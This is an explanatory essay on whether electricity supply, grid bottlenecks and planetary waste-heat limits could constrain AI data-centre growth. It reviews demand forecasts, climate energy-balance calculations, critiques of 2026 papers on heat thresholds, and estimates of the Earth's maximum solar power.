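Some projects fail because residents or officials refuse them. In the second quarter of 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth about $98 billion. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that by September 2026, opposition was threatening prominent projects backed by the largest technology companies. Some places have adopted moratoria on new data centres, and lawsuits now challenge these as unconstitutional, according to a Heatmap headline listed in Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 46*.

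Higher electricity bills are one of the main complaints about data centres. A Virginia state study found that data centres could add $14 to $37 to monthly household bills there by 2040. In mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, wholesale prices were 76 percent higher in early 2026 than a year before, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. But the states with the most data centres often had smaller price rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025. Data centres can hold prices down by spreading a grid's fixed costs over more electricity, but the new lines and power stations built to supply them add to those costs. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that an advisory board to the US energy secretary has recommended tariffs that make data centres share or cover the cost of the upgrades they cause.

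A refused project often moves to another site. EPRI finds new data centre capacity emerging in Ohio, Indiana, Pennsylvania and Louisiana, which had little before, and takes this as a sign that developers now prioritise power and land. But developers still prefer to build near cities. Of the 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, so most future projects will probably have neighbours who can object.

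### Why power might stop AI's growth this decade

In *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls electricity supply the binding constraint on computing capacity. The argument is mostly about lead times. A turbine ordered in December 2026 with a five-year wait will arrive at the end of 2031, and many new power lines and grid connections involve similar waits. Most of the firm power available in 2030 must therefore come from plants that already exist or are already on order, however much AI companies are willing to spend now. Goldman Sachs expects only 50 to 60 percent of planned data-centre capacity to come online, according to Martucci, who lists shortages of equipment and skilled workers among the obstacles.

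Growth in total AI data centre capacity has not yet slowed as this argument would suggest. AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025, and the record for the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Sales of AI chips kept up their growth through the third quarter of 2026. Chip sales are weaker evidence than running data centres, since chips can sit in a warehouse, but buyers would be unlikely to keep ordering at this rate for years if they could not power them.

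Power could still become the limit before 2030. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) cites a projection by Epoch AI and EPRI that AI computing will need 100 GW worldwide in 2030 if growth stays at its 2025 rate. The IEA's Base Case implies a similar figure. AI-focused sites used 17 GW on average in 2025, a little over half of their year-end capacity, and at the same ratio the 465 TWh projected for 2030 would require about 93 GW of capacity. Grid operators and turbine makers would have to support roughly three times the AI capacity of 2025 within five years, and much more if chip sales continue on their present trend.

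### What buyers can pay for

Ostrovsky, writing for Epoch AI, expects that the United States can probably supply the power AI needs, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. The IEA puts the capital cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its chips, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, or about a dollar per kilowatt-hour over five years of continuous running. Electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour adds little, and switching from that to on-site gas power at 20 cents would raise the total by only about 13 percent. A company that leaves its chips idle for a year to save on electricity therefore loses far more than it saves. Handmer likewise describes the largest AI companies as sensitive to whether they can get power but hardly at all to its price.

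Elon Musk's company xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in Memphis in 122 days by installing gas turbines on the site. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods. xAI scaled the turbines back once it had a grid connection and batteries.

Within a few years, paying more for turbines mainly decides who gets the next one and does little to shorten the queue. Data centres could outbid many other buyers, and they account for less than a tenth of the expected growth in world electricity demand to 2030, so the queue is less of an obstacle for them. The United States also has enough electricity overall. Planned generation looks sufficient on paper, according to Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow*, although data centres may absorb nearly half of the new capacity. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026)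 uses grid data to show that the problem is local and complicated rather than a national shortage. Gillett also says the difficulty is getting electricity to where it is needed.

Money helps less with getting permits and rights of way for new lines, or with winning over neighbours. The argument that companies can spend their way past power shortages is therefore strong for a company that can choose among many sites but weak for one tied to Northern Virginia. It also leaves out the losing bidders, since a factory or utility that gives up its turbine to a data centre still needs the power.

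### Lovins and the forecasts that failed

The energy analyst Amory Lovins doubts that much of the forecast demand from data centres will appear. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025), he recalls that the US coal industry claimed in 1999 that information technology would need half of the nation's electricity by 2020. Officials believed the claim, and companies built hundreds of power plants that nobody needed. Data centres used 1.9 percent of US electricity in 2018.

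Lovins sees the same conditions today. Nobody knows how much AI people will use or how much electricity each use will take, and errors in the two estimates multiply. He estimates that technical efficiency improves roughly fourfold a year. Forecasters extrapolate growth in a few hotspots to the whole country, while 36 states subsidise data centres and utilities profit by expanding. If the expected demand doesn't materialise, other customers may pay for the unused plants. The three main US credit-rating agencies gave a similar warning in 2024. Lovins wants regulators to make developers guarantee their payments for power, backed by bonds or insurance.

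Part of this has held up well. Connection requests in Texas more than doubled between early 2025 and January 2026, but when the IEA reported in 2026, the state's peak demand had still not exceeded its 2023 record. His estimate of AI's consumption now looks too low. He put AI at 11 percent of data-centre power in 2025, while the IEA's figures for AI-focused sites imply nearly a third. He also wrote that AI-driven growth was barely distinguishable from noise, but data-centre consumption then grew by 17 percent in 2025 despite efficiency gains. In *Powering AI*, the consultancy McKinsey considers overbuilding unlikely and a short-term shortfall likely, though it advises many of the companies that would do the building.

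Forecasts have also been too low. Berkeley Lab's 2016 report projected flat electricity use by US data centres, according to *Primary documents*, a wiki on data-centre energy. In December 2024, Berkeley Lab reported that the data centres' load had tripled over a decade. The 2016 report gave efficiency too much weight and did not anticipate AI, whereas the coal industry had extrapolated growth and underrated efficiency.

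More recent forecasts have missed by less, again in both directions. Early in 2024 the IEA warned that data centres and cryptocurrency could together use over 1,000 TWh in 2026. NYU DRI still gives that figure for data centres alone, but another year of 17 percent growth would bring them to only about 570 TWh. Berkeley Lab's December 2024 estimate for 2024 proved slightly high. Actual use was at the low end of its range, mainly because manufacturers had shipped fewer GPUs than reported and servers answering requests drew less power than assumed. EPRI's 2024 projection proved too low within two years. EPRI now expects data centres to use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity in 2030, about 60 percent more than it projected in 2024. The IEA's 2025 projection of growth in 2025 was about right.

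A forecast based on equipment already ordered can therefore be useful for a year or two. Beyond that, the record gives little reason to trust a single number, and agreement between forecasters is weaker evidence than it seems. The IEA extended Berkeley Lab's method to the rest of the world, according to Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026*, so the two would share many of the same errors. EPRI instead follows individual projects and assumes different shares of them will go ahead. It treats announced capacity as a sign of what is in the pipeline, not as a forecast of peak demand.

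Ostrovsky points out that US power generation has not grown for decades because demand did not grow. Manufacturers and grid operators had no reason to expand, and today's waits reflect how long they take to respond when demand suddenly returns. A five-year queue for turbines is good evidence that supply cannot jump by 2028, but it doesn't show how many turbines, panels or reactors people could eventually build. That depends first on how much heat the Earth can get rid of, and then on how much energy it can provide.

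## How much waste heat the Earth can shed

Heat from a data centre, a car or a factory ends up in the air, the ground or the sea, and it can leave the Earth only as infrared radiation. A warmer planet radiates more, so when people release extra heat, the planet warms until it radiates that heat away too. The amount of waste heat the Earth can shed therefore depends on how much warming people will accept.

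### The energy balance

The Earth's temperature is steady only when as much energy leaves as arrives. Its surface is four times as large as the disc of sunlight it intercepts, so the sun's 1,360 watts per square metre (W/m²) averages 340 W/m² over the whole surface. According to NASA Earth Observatory, clouds, ice and other bright surfaces reflect roughly 30 percent of this back to space, a share called the planet's albedo. The planet absorbs the remaining 238 W/m².

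Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, add waste heat to this balance to work out how long planets with growing energy use could support life:

absorbed sunlight + waste heat = infrared emitted

(S ÷ 4) × (1 − A) + Q = τ × σ × T⁴

S is the incoming sunlight, 1,360 W/m², A is the albedo, Q is the waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, and T is the average surface temperature in kelvin. A perfectly black surface radiates σT⁴, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. The factor τ accounts for greenhouse gases, which absorb part of that radiation and send some of it back down. At the present average of 288 kelvin (15°C), a black surface would emit 390 W/m², but only 238 W/m² leave the planet, so τ is about 0.61.

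If T₀ is the temperature without waste heat, the warming is

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q ÷ ((1 − A) × S))^¼ − 1]

The greenhouse factor τ cancels out. For small amounts of waste heat the formula simplifies to

ΔT ≈ T₀ × Q ÷ ((1 − A) × S) = 288 × Q ÷ 952 ≈ 0.3 × Q

Warming the Earth by one degree therefore takes about 3.3 W/m² of waste heat. Over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres, that is about 1,700 TW, or 85 times the 20 TW that people use now.

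Hein and Rudelle (2020) get nearly the same answer from a slightly different model in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*. They estimate warming by multiplying the ratio of waste heat to incoming sunlight by 114°C, so each degree of warming corresponds to about 1,500 TW of waste heat. Both models assume that warming changes nothing else about the planet.

Warming also causes changes that warm the planet further. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice expose darker ground and water that absorb more sunlight. Arnold (2016), in *Global Warming by Anthropogenic Heat, a Main Problem of Fusion Techniques*, multiplies the simple warming estimate by 1.5 to allow for such feedbacks. This lowers the heat needed for one degree of warming to about 2.4 W/m², and he thinks the adjusted warming estimate is probably still too low.

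Research on carbon dioxide supports a larger correction. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 W/m² to the planet's energy balance. Climate scientists' central estimate is that this eventually causes 3°C of warming, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. If waste heat has the same effect per watt, one degree of warming takes about 1.3 W/m², or 660 TW, which is 33 times present energy use. The likely range corresponds to 500 to 800 TW. Waste heat may not act exactly like carbon dioxide, because people release it at the surface and in particular places. But the feedbacks respond mainly to surface temperature, whatever caused the warming, so 660 TW is the better guide.

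The oceans absorb heat for decades to centuries, which would delay the full warming. Waste heat stops heating the planet when the machines stop, whereas Hein and Rudelle treat warming from greenhouse gases as irreversible for at least a thousand years.

### Waste heat today

Human energy use adds about 0.04 W/m² of heat, compared with 2.7 W/m² from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air, according to figures in Balbi and Lingam's paper. By the simple formula, present waste heat warms the Earth by about 0.01°C, or about 0.03°C with feedbacks. Data centres, which use 55 GW on average, contribute about 0.0001 W/m², or about 1/25,000 as much as the added greenhouse gases.

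Some researchers have given waste heat a much larger role in global warming. Arnold describes a 2003 paper by Bo Nordell that attributed 0.7°C of warming since 1880 to 0.02 W/m² of heat from human activity, and a 2009 paper by Nordell and Bruno Gervet that attributed 74 percent of global warming to this heat. The energy balance rules out such a large role, because 0.02 W/m² would warm the surface by less than 0.02°C even with feedbacks.

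The global average hides large local differences. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a page from the organisation that runs the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, puts average waste heat in 2005 at 0.39 W/m² over the continental United States and 0.68 W/m² over western Europe. These figures are up to 40 percent of the local heating from carbon dioxide.

### An old calculation

The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko calculated in 1961 that if energy use kept growing at the same rate, its waste heat would become comparable with the energy from the sun in less than two hundred years. Another early warning, which Arnold quotes, assumed growth of 4 percent a year, which would multiply energy use about 2,500-fold in two centuries. Growth has since averaged about 2 percent, and at that rate the same increase would take four centuries.

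In 1973 the nuclear physicist Robert Döpel used a simple radiation balance to calculate how much continued growth in energy use would warm the Earth. He was interested in nuclear fusion, whose fuel supply would hardly limit that growth. Two years later the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner considered whether waste heat limits technological civilisations on any planet, a question Balbi and Lingam take up again.

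The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson came to the problem independently during a 2007 seminar on climate change, according to Common Dreams (2009). In 2008 he calculated that 2 percent annual growth in non-renewable energy use would warm the planet by 3°C in about 280 years. Balbi and Lingam cite his estimate of roughly 10°C of warming after 350 years.

In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Thomas Murphy extended the calculation to the boiling point of water. He assumed that energy use grows 2.3 percent a year, a rate he chose because it multiplies energy use by ten each century. Energy use would reach about 100 TW in 2100 and 1,000 TW in 2200, and the Earth's surface would reach 100°C in just over 400 years. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018) estimates that using 22,000 TW would warm the Earth by 12°C. Energy use would reach that level by 2370 at 2 percent annual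 growth, or by 2290 at 2.6 percent.

These results agree because they come from nearly the same equation, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The equation is sound, and the dates depend mostly on the growth rate. At 2 percent growth, a given warming would arrive only 35 years sooner if the planet were twice as sensitive to heat, whereas halving the growth rate would double the wait.

There are no good grounds for assuming that energy use will grow steadily for centuries. Murphy extrapolates the trend only to show that it has to end. He thinks energy use will more likely peak and decline, possibly within decades, and considers it implausible that the economy will grow enough for waste heat to become a real concern. He bases this on slowing population growth and the end of cheap fossil fuels, which both matter less if machines come to do most of the work of building power plants.

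### What climate models add

The simple energy balance treats the Earth as a single point, so it cannot show where the warming would occur. Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate the winds, temperature and rain in each. *The Impact of Waste Heat Release on Climate* (Williams, Kromer and Gilchrist, 1979) describes several early experiments by Warren Washington with NCAR's model. In one, he added 24 W/m² over all land and ice. The surface warmed by 1 to 2°C on average and by 8°C over Siberia and northern Canada. In another, he assumed 20 billion people using 15 kilowatts each, a total of 300 TW, and distributed the heat according to population. The effect was no larger than the model's random variation. By the simple energy balance, 300 TW would warm the planet by a few tenths of a degree, which a short simulation could easily miss.

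Williams's team then tested the effect of releasing the heat from only one or two places. They used a British Meteorological Office model of the Northern Hemisphere and added 150 or 300 TW at "energy parks" in the Atlantic and Pacific, each covering about 440,000 square kilometres. Each run simulated 80 days under January conditions, and the team compared the last 40 days with three runs without the extra heat. The heat changed air pressure far from the parks, and the changes were not proportional to the amount of heat. In a run that let the top 10 metres of sea under the parks warm, that water warmed by about 4°C.

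The other runs held sea temperatures fixed, so they could not show how much the planet would warm in the long term. They do suggest that releasing hundreds of terawatts of heat in a few places could change the weather across a continent, even if the global average temperature rose only slightly. That would matter if people built enormous computing and power complexes at a handful of sites.

Mark Flanner at NCAR ran more realistic simulations, described in *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* (Flanner, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009). He took each country's energy use from official statistics and distributed it by population density, because people use most energy close to where they live. He varied the heat by season and time of day and released it into the lowest layer of the model's atmosphere. Heat from non-renewable energy averaged 0.028 W/m² worldwide in 2005.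 In his scenarios it rose to 0.06 W/m² in 2040 and 0.19 W/m² (about 97 TW) in 2100.

Flanner ran the model until the climate settled at each level of heat. The 2100 scenario warmed the surface by 0.4 to 0.9°C over whole continental regions, while the 2005 and 2040 scenarios produced no statistically significant warming at that scale. But individual model cells that received more than 3 W/m² had significant warming even at present levels. Waste heat over the Netherlands already averaged 4.2 W/m².

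The continental result is much larger than the global average the simple formula gives for the same heat, which is 0.06°C without feedbacks and about 0.15°C with them. Most of the difference comes from location, since people release their heat on a small part of the planet's land. Balbi and Lingam put 1.2 W/m², the 2100 average for the United States and western Europe, into their formula and got 0.36°C, compared with 0.44 to 0.54°C in Flanner's simulations of those regions. They consider this good agreement, but it is partly luck, because their formula leaves out both the winds that carry heat away from a region and the feedbacks that amplify warming, which have opposite effects on the result.

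It is less clear whether today's waste heat affects distant weather. Zhang, Cai and Hu (2013), in *Energy consumption and the unexplained winter warming over northern Asia*, argue that it could disrupt normal atmospheric circulation. People released 15.8 TW in 2006, only about 0.3 percent of the heat that air and oceans carry towards the poles, but much of it enters the air in a few populated regions. The proposal does not change the global limit, but it is another reason to doubt that a safe global average is safe everywhere.

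### Why the source of the energy matters

Coal, oil, gas and uranium hold energy that would otherwise have stayed stored for millions of years or longer. Using them adds heat to the planet, and so would fusion. Solar power collected in space and beamed to the ground would do the same, because that sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth. Geothermal power brings up heat from the interior faster than it would escape naturally.

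Wind and hydroelectric power add no heat overall. The energy in wind and rivers comes from sunlight and would become heat anyway through friction, so a turbine only changes where and when this happens. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call both solar and wind power thermodynamically safe. Flanner and his colleagues noted in 2009 that this is only approximately true for solar panels, because they are usually darker than the ground they cover.

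A solar panel that turns 25 percent of the sunlight on it into electricity and reflects 10 percent needs 4 watts of sunlight to produce 1 watt of electricity, and it absorbs 3.6 of those 4 watts. A surface in its place that reflected 30 percent, like the planet as a whole, would have absorbed 2.8 watts. The panel therefore adds 0.8 watts of heat. This already includes the electricity, which becomes heat wherever people use it.

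A thermal power station that turns a third of its fuel's energy into electricity releases 3 watts of new heat for each watt of electricity. The best gas plants are almost 60 percent efficient and release about 1.7 watts. A fission or fusion plant that drives steam turbines would release close to 3 watts. Per unit of electricity, solar panels therefore add roughly a quarter as much heat as most thermal plants and about half as much as the best.

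The heat a panel adds depends strongly on the ground beneath it. The same panel would add 1.2 watts on pale desert sand that reflects 40 percent of sunlight, but 0.4 watts on grassland that reflects 20 percent. Dark forest and open ocean reflect about as little as the panel or less, so panels there would add almost nothing and might cool the planet slightly. The true effect is a little smaller because the air absorbs some of the light that bright ground reflects. Balbi and Lingam note that field studies have found both warming and cooling around solar farms.

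Panels with 35 percent efficiency would add about 0.6 watts of heat instead of 0.8. A coating could also reflect the infrared light that silicon cannot turn into electricity, which carries about a fifth of the energy in sunlight. Panels with this coating would reflect nearly as large a share of sunlight as the Earth does on average, which would remove most of the extra heat.

Even solar power would run into a heat limit eventually. Balbi and Lingam consider an extreme case in which solar panels cover the whole Earth and reflect no sunlight. The planet would then absorb 340 W/m² instead of 238, and their formula gives warming of about 27°C before feedbacks.

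### How much warming to accept

The limit on waste heat depends on how much warming is considered tolerable. Hein and Rudelle choose 7°C above pre-industrial levels, partly because an earlier study estimated that some regions would then become barely habitable. The wet-bulb temperature there, which combines heat and humidity, would sometimes exceed 35°C, and people could not cool themselves by sweating. Hein and Rudelle allow 2 to 5°C for greenhouse warming, which leaves 2 to 5°C for waste heat, or about 3,000 to 7,600 TW in their model.

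This threshold is very permissive. Balbi and Lingam cite work suggesting that rapid warming of 6°C could cause a global collapse of biodiversity. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set out to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. People who take those goals seriously would be unlikely to accept several more degrees of warming in return for more computing. An allowance of 0.1°C to 1°C is more realistic.

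The table uses the estimate of 660 TW per degree, which includes feedbacks. It assumes that thermal plants add 3 watts of heat per watt of electricity and solar panels add 0.8.

| Additional warming | New heat | Electricity from thermal plants | Electricity from solar panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 66 TW | 22 TW | 83 TW |
| 1°C | 660 TW | 220 TW | 830 TW |
| 3°C | 2,000 TW | 660 TW | 2,500 TW |

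Without feedbacks, every figure would be about 2.5 times as high. The solar column accounts only for the heat limit, and collecting that much sunlight might be impossible for other reasons.

Even in the strictest row, thermal plants could supply 22 TW of electricity, about 400 times what data centres use now, while warming the Earth by a tenth of a degree. Heat will therefore not limit AI on a planetary scale as long as growth resembles anything seen so far. It would become a limit only if total electricity production grew to many times today's level.

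### Two warnings from 2026

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) defines a "Kelvin Limit" at which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. The paper finds that AI's electricity use grew 15 percent a year over the past five years. If that growth continued, the Earth would reach the limit in 67 years.

Their formula for the time is

time = (1 ÷ growth rate) × ln[(absorbed sunlight ÷ starting energy use) × ((373 ÷ T₀)⁴ − 1)]

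The calculation starts from 633 exajoules (633 × 10¹⁸ joules) a year, or 20 TW, which is all the energy people use. The 67-year figure therefore assumes that energy use for cars, heating, steelworks and everything else also grows by 15 percent a year. According to the paper's own figures, world energy use has grown by about 2.1 percent a year since 1964.

Starting with data centres' 55 GW instead gives about 100 years. The calculation also implies a starting temperature near 255 kelvin, the temperature at which the Earth appears to radiate when seen from space. Using the surface temperature of 288 kelvin would shorten the paper's 67 years to 62, so this error matters much less than the starting energy use. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a commentary on the paper from DSHR's Blog, misread the starting figure as data centres alone, which is understandable because the paper presents the growth rate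 as AI's.

DSHR's Blog also points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before its oceans boiled. Balbi and Lingam estimate that a planet could start losing its water to space at about 330 kelvin (57°C). If data centres alone kept growing at 15 percent a year, their heat would cause one degree of warming after roughly 55 to 63 years, depending on whether thermal plants supplied them. This date is more useful than the date of boiling, which is some 40 years later.

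Growth at this pace would face many other obstacles first. After 27 years, data centres would use as much electricity as the whole world does now, and after 39 years, as much energy as people now use in all forms. Reaching the boiling point would take more power than all the sunlight that strikes the Earth, so fusion or some other new source would have to supply it. Nachtrieb and Smith acknowledge that rising electricity prices and better efficiency could slow growth earlier. They also call collecting solar energy in space the obvious next step if growth continues. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit from that step.

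Zhu and Zhu (2026) calculate a much earlier date in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*. They conclude that "anthropogenic heat accumulation" will breach a critical threshold of 1.5°C of warming, which they put about 0.3°C away, within 6.5 years. They estimate that warming the planet by 1°C takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules, so the remaining 0.3°C takes 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth now gains 1.36 W/m² more than it loses, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, and at that rate it would accumulate the remaining heat in 6.5 years.

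That yearly gain is mainly sunlight that the planet would have radiated back to space if people had not added greenhouse gases to the air. Almost none of it is waste heat. All human energy use releases about 6.3 × 10²⁰ joules a year, which would be under 3 percent of the gain even if none of it escaped to space. Data centres release about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ joules a year. If heat were their only effect, turning off every data centre in the world would extend the 6.5 years by about four and a half hours.

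Zhu and Zhu call AI's heat a minor factor at present, and their estimate without AI is 6.5 years. But they suggest that heat from fast-growing AI could shorten the period to 4 or 5 years. That would require AI to release an average of about 200 to 430 TW of new heat over those years, 10 to 20 times all human energy use today. Utilities are struggling to connect tens of gigawatts by 2030, so this scenario is physically unachievable.

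The 6.5-year figure is doubtful even as a forecast of greenhouse warming, because it implies warming of nearly half a degree per decade, faster than most estimates of the recent rate. The 1.5°C threshold is a political goal based on rising risks, and crossing it would not by itself make ecosystems collapse. The paper is better read as a warning about greenhouse gases, which AI adds to when it runs on fossil fuels. Those emissions are a much more urgent problem than the heat from AI chips.

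### Reflecting more sunlight

The Earth could also shed more waste heat at the same temperature if it reflected more sunlight. Raising the albedo from 0.30 to 0.31 would reduce absorbed sunlight by 3.4 W/m², enough to offset about 1,700 TW of new heat. Feedbacks don't reduce this figure, because they respond to changes in average temperature, which would stay the same.

The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines showed that this kind of cooling works. It put particles into the stratosphere that reflected sunlight and cooled the planet by about half a degree for a year or two. People could spray similar particles from aircraft or try to brighten clouds over the ocean.

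At its present temperature, the Earth emits 238 W/m², or about 121,000 TW in total. Even if people reflected all sunlight, shedding more waste heat than that would require a warmer planet or a weaker greenhouse effect. Approaching this limit would mean replacing sunlight with machine heat and ending photosynthesis, so the practical limit is far lower.

Smaller increases in reflection have drawbacks too. Waste heat warms particular places day and night, while reflection cools mostly in daytime and where sunlight is strongest. The global average temperature could stay the same while some regions became hotter, others colder, and rainfall shifted. Dimming sunlight would also slightly reduce the output of solar panels and the growth of some crops.

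The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a few years, so people would have to keep replacing them for as long as the machines ran. If they stopped while 1,700 TW of waste heat continued, the planet would head towards about 2.6°C of warming, much of it within a few decades. A society that depended on the particles would need political institutions that could keep replacing them through wars and economic crises.

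Reflecting more sunlight from the ground is less risky. A square metre of the solar panels described above absorbs an extra 20 percent of the sunlight that falls on it. Brightening another square metre nearby to reflect 50 percent instead of 30 would cancel most of that extra heat. Solar farms could offset much of their own warming this way, but they would need about twice as much land.

Removing greenhouse gases from the air would also let the Earth shed more waste heat without extra warming. The gases that people have added trap 2.7 W/m², about as much as 1,400 TW of waste heat would add. Removing all of them would therefore allow 70 times today's energy use with no more eventual warming than present greenhouse gas levels will cause. This would be an enormous task, and people might then prefer a cooler planet to more computing.

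## How much power the Earth could supply, and the computing it could run

The heat limit matters only if people can generate hundreds of terawatts. Coal, uranium and other fuels are finite stocks that people can use as fast as they like. Wind and sunlight never run out, but they arrive at a fixed rate, which limits how much power people can have at any one time.

### Fuels in the ground and the sea

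Nachtrieb and Smith, who calculated when growing energy use would boil the oceans, also added up the fuel that is left. The table gives their totals in exajoules (EJ). For comparison, the world uses 633 EJ a year. The last column is based on the assumption that power stations turn a third of the fuel's energy into electricity.

| Fuel | Energy left (EJ) | How long it would last at today's total energy use | How long it could supply 100 TW of electricity |
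|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 578,000 | 900 years | 61 years |
| Oil | 33,400 | 53 years | 3.5 years |
| Natural gas | 27,400 | 43 years | 3 years |
| Uranium, in ordinary reactors | 5,600 | 9 years | 7 months |
| Deuterium in seawater | 15.8 trillion | 25 billion years | 1.7 billion years |

The first four rows show resources, which include deposits that nobody can mine at a profit today. Coal reserves, which companies could mine profitably now, are about a twentieth of the total. Climate limits would prevent people from burning most of the coal anyway, because burning all of it would release about 55,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly 17 times as much as the atmosphere now holds.

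The uranium total is small because ordinary reactors get most of their energy from uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Breeder reactors turn the rest into usable fuel and could in principle get about 150 times as much energy from the same ore, more than all fossil fuels contain. Seawater holds another 4.5 billion tonnes of uranium, at about three milligrams per tonne of water. Breeder reactors could use it to supply 100 TW of electricity for almost 40,000 years, but nobody extracts uranium from seawater commercially.

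Each cubic metre of seawater contains 33 grams of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that releases energy when its nuclei fuse. Nachtrieb and Smith assume a chain of reactions in which six deuterium nuclei release 43.2 million electronvolts. That gives about 11 trillion joules per cubic metre of seawater, the energy in 270 tonnes of oil. No fusion power station exists yet, and most designs fuse deuterium with tritium, a still heavier hydrogen that operators would have to make from lithium. Those designs would run short of lithium long before deuterium.

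If engineers master pure deuterium fusion, heat will limit its use long before fuel does. A steady release of 660 TW of new heat would warm the planet by about 1°C, and the deuterium could sustain that for some 760 million years. Nachtrieb and Smith's formulas imply that if energy use grew by 15 percent a year, the oceans would boil after 67 years, while the deuterium would last for about 147. Their simulation evidently does not apply their heat limit, because supply keeps up with demand until the deuterium runs out in 2200, about a century after the surface would have reached boiling point.

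### Wind, rivers and underground heat

Sunlight drives the winds with roughly 1,000 TW of power, which friction turns into heat. Turbines can collect only a small part of this. A large wind farm slows the air that reaches its inner turbines, so over a wide area it yields about one watt per square metre at best. Covering all ice-free land would give about 130 TW, and covering a tenth of it would give about 13 TW, which is less than people use now.

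The other natural flows are smaller. The world's rivers together release about 5 TW as they flow to the sea, and dams can capture only part of that. About 47 TW of heat rises through the Earth's surface from the interior, mostly at temperatures too low to generate electricity. Wind and rivers could supply many times what data centres use today, but only sunlight could supply a petawatt year after year without adding new heat equal to all the energy released.

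### How much solar power

A little over half of the 170,000 TW of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere reaches the surface, an average of about 185 watts per square metre over day and night, land and sea. Published estimates of the maximum solar power supply differ mainly in their assumptions about how much of the surface panels cover and how efficient the panels are.

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives one of the lower figures. Forethought interviewed him about his series on the industrial explosion, the very fast growth that could follow once machines build more machines without human labour. Binder assumes solar panels that turn 25 percent of sunlight into electricity. At a sunny site that receives an average of 200 watts per square metre, they would produce 50 watts per square metre, which losses from dust, high temperatures and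 wiring would reduce to 40. Multiplying that by the Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land gives 6 PW.

This is a slight overestimate, because much of the land is less sunny than Binder's example and a tenth of it is Antarctica. The efficiency is plausible but not yet routine. Binder assumes thin cells with two light-absorbing layers, one for visible light and one for infrared. Such cells have reached 28 percent efficiency in the laboratory, and finished panels would be a little less efficient.

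Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, starts instead from the total sunlight that reaches the Earth. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he considers harvesting 5 or 10 percent of it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human mental work.) That share of sunlight is 8.5 to 17 PW, or one to two million watts per person. He gives the percentage as a rough estimate of what very efficient panels could collect, or of what the Earth could sustain, and does not derive it from a layout of panels. He says heat is one of the things that could stop further growth.

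Shulman had earlier made a higher estimate in *Terrestrial solar energy could eventually support extremely large economies and populations* (2020), where he calculated that solar energy could supply about 20 PW, a thousand times what civilisation uses. This would require covering most of the planet, including the oceans, with cells nearly as efficient as the best in laboratories. Companies have already floated panels on reservoirs, and one analyst estimates that this adds 10 to 15 percent or more to the cost. Open ocean is rougher and farther from users, so Shulman expects people to build there only if demand for energy has grown enormously and land has become expensive.

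Forethought gives the highest ceiling, estimating that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold. People use 20 TW of energy in all forms, so this increase would bring the total to 60 PW.

| Estimate | Power | Share of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | 6 PW | 3.5% | All land, panels 25% efficient |
| 80,000 Hours interview | 8.5–17 PW | 5–10% | A round share of all sunlight |
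| Shulman, 2020 | about 20 PW | 12% | Most land and sea, the best cells |
| Forethought | 60 PW | 35% | 3,000 times all present energy use |

Most of the difference between 6 and 20 PW comes from the oceans. At Binder's 40 watts per square metre, panels over the whole planet would produce 20 PW, which matches Shulman's thousandfold estimate. Forethought's 3,000-fold rise would mean 60 PW if it refers to all energy use. That would take three times as much power from each square metre, or about 64 percent of the sunlight reaching the surface. The best laboratory cells convert 39 percent of ordinary sunlight, so no known panel could do this. If the rise applies to electricity alone, the baseline is 3.3 TW and the ceiling is 10 PW, well within the range of the other estimates. Estimates given in watts avoid this ambiguity.

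*Constraints on Terrestrial Solar* gives a far lower ceiling of about twice present energy use, or five times if a joule of electricity counts for as much as 2.5 joules of fuel. The estimate draws on a 2020 paper by Elise Dupont and colleagues, which limits solar power by physical constraints and by how much energy panels return for the energy invested in them. Twice present use is about 36 TW, which at Binder's rate would need 0.6 percent of the world's land. The ceiling is therefore low because of the energy it takes to build a solar power system, not because of a lack of sunlight or land, and panels that took less energy to make would raise it.

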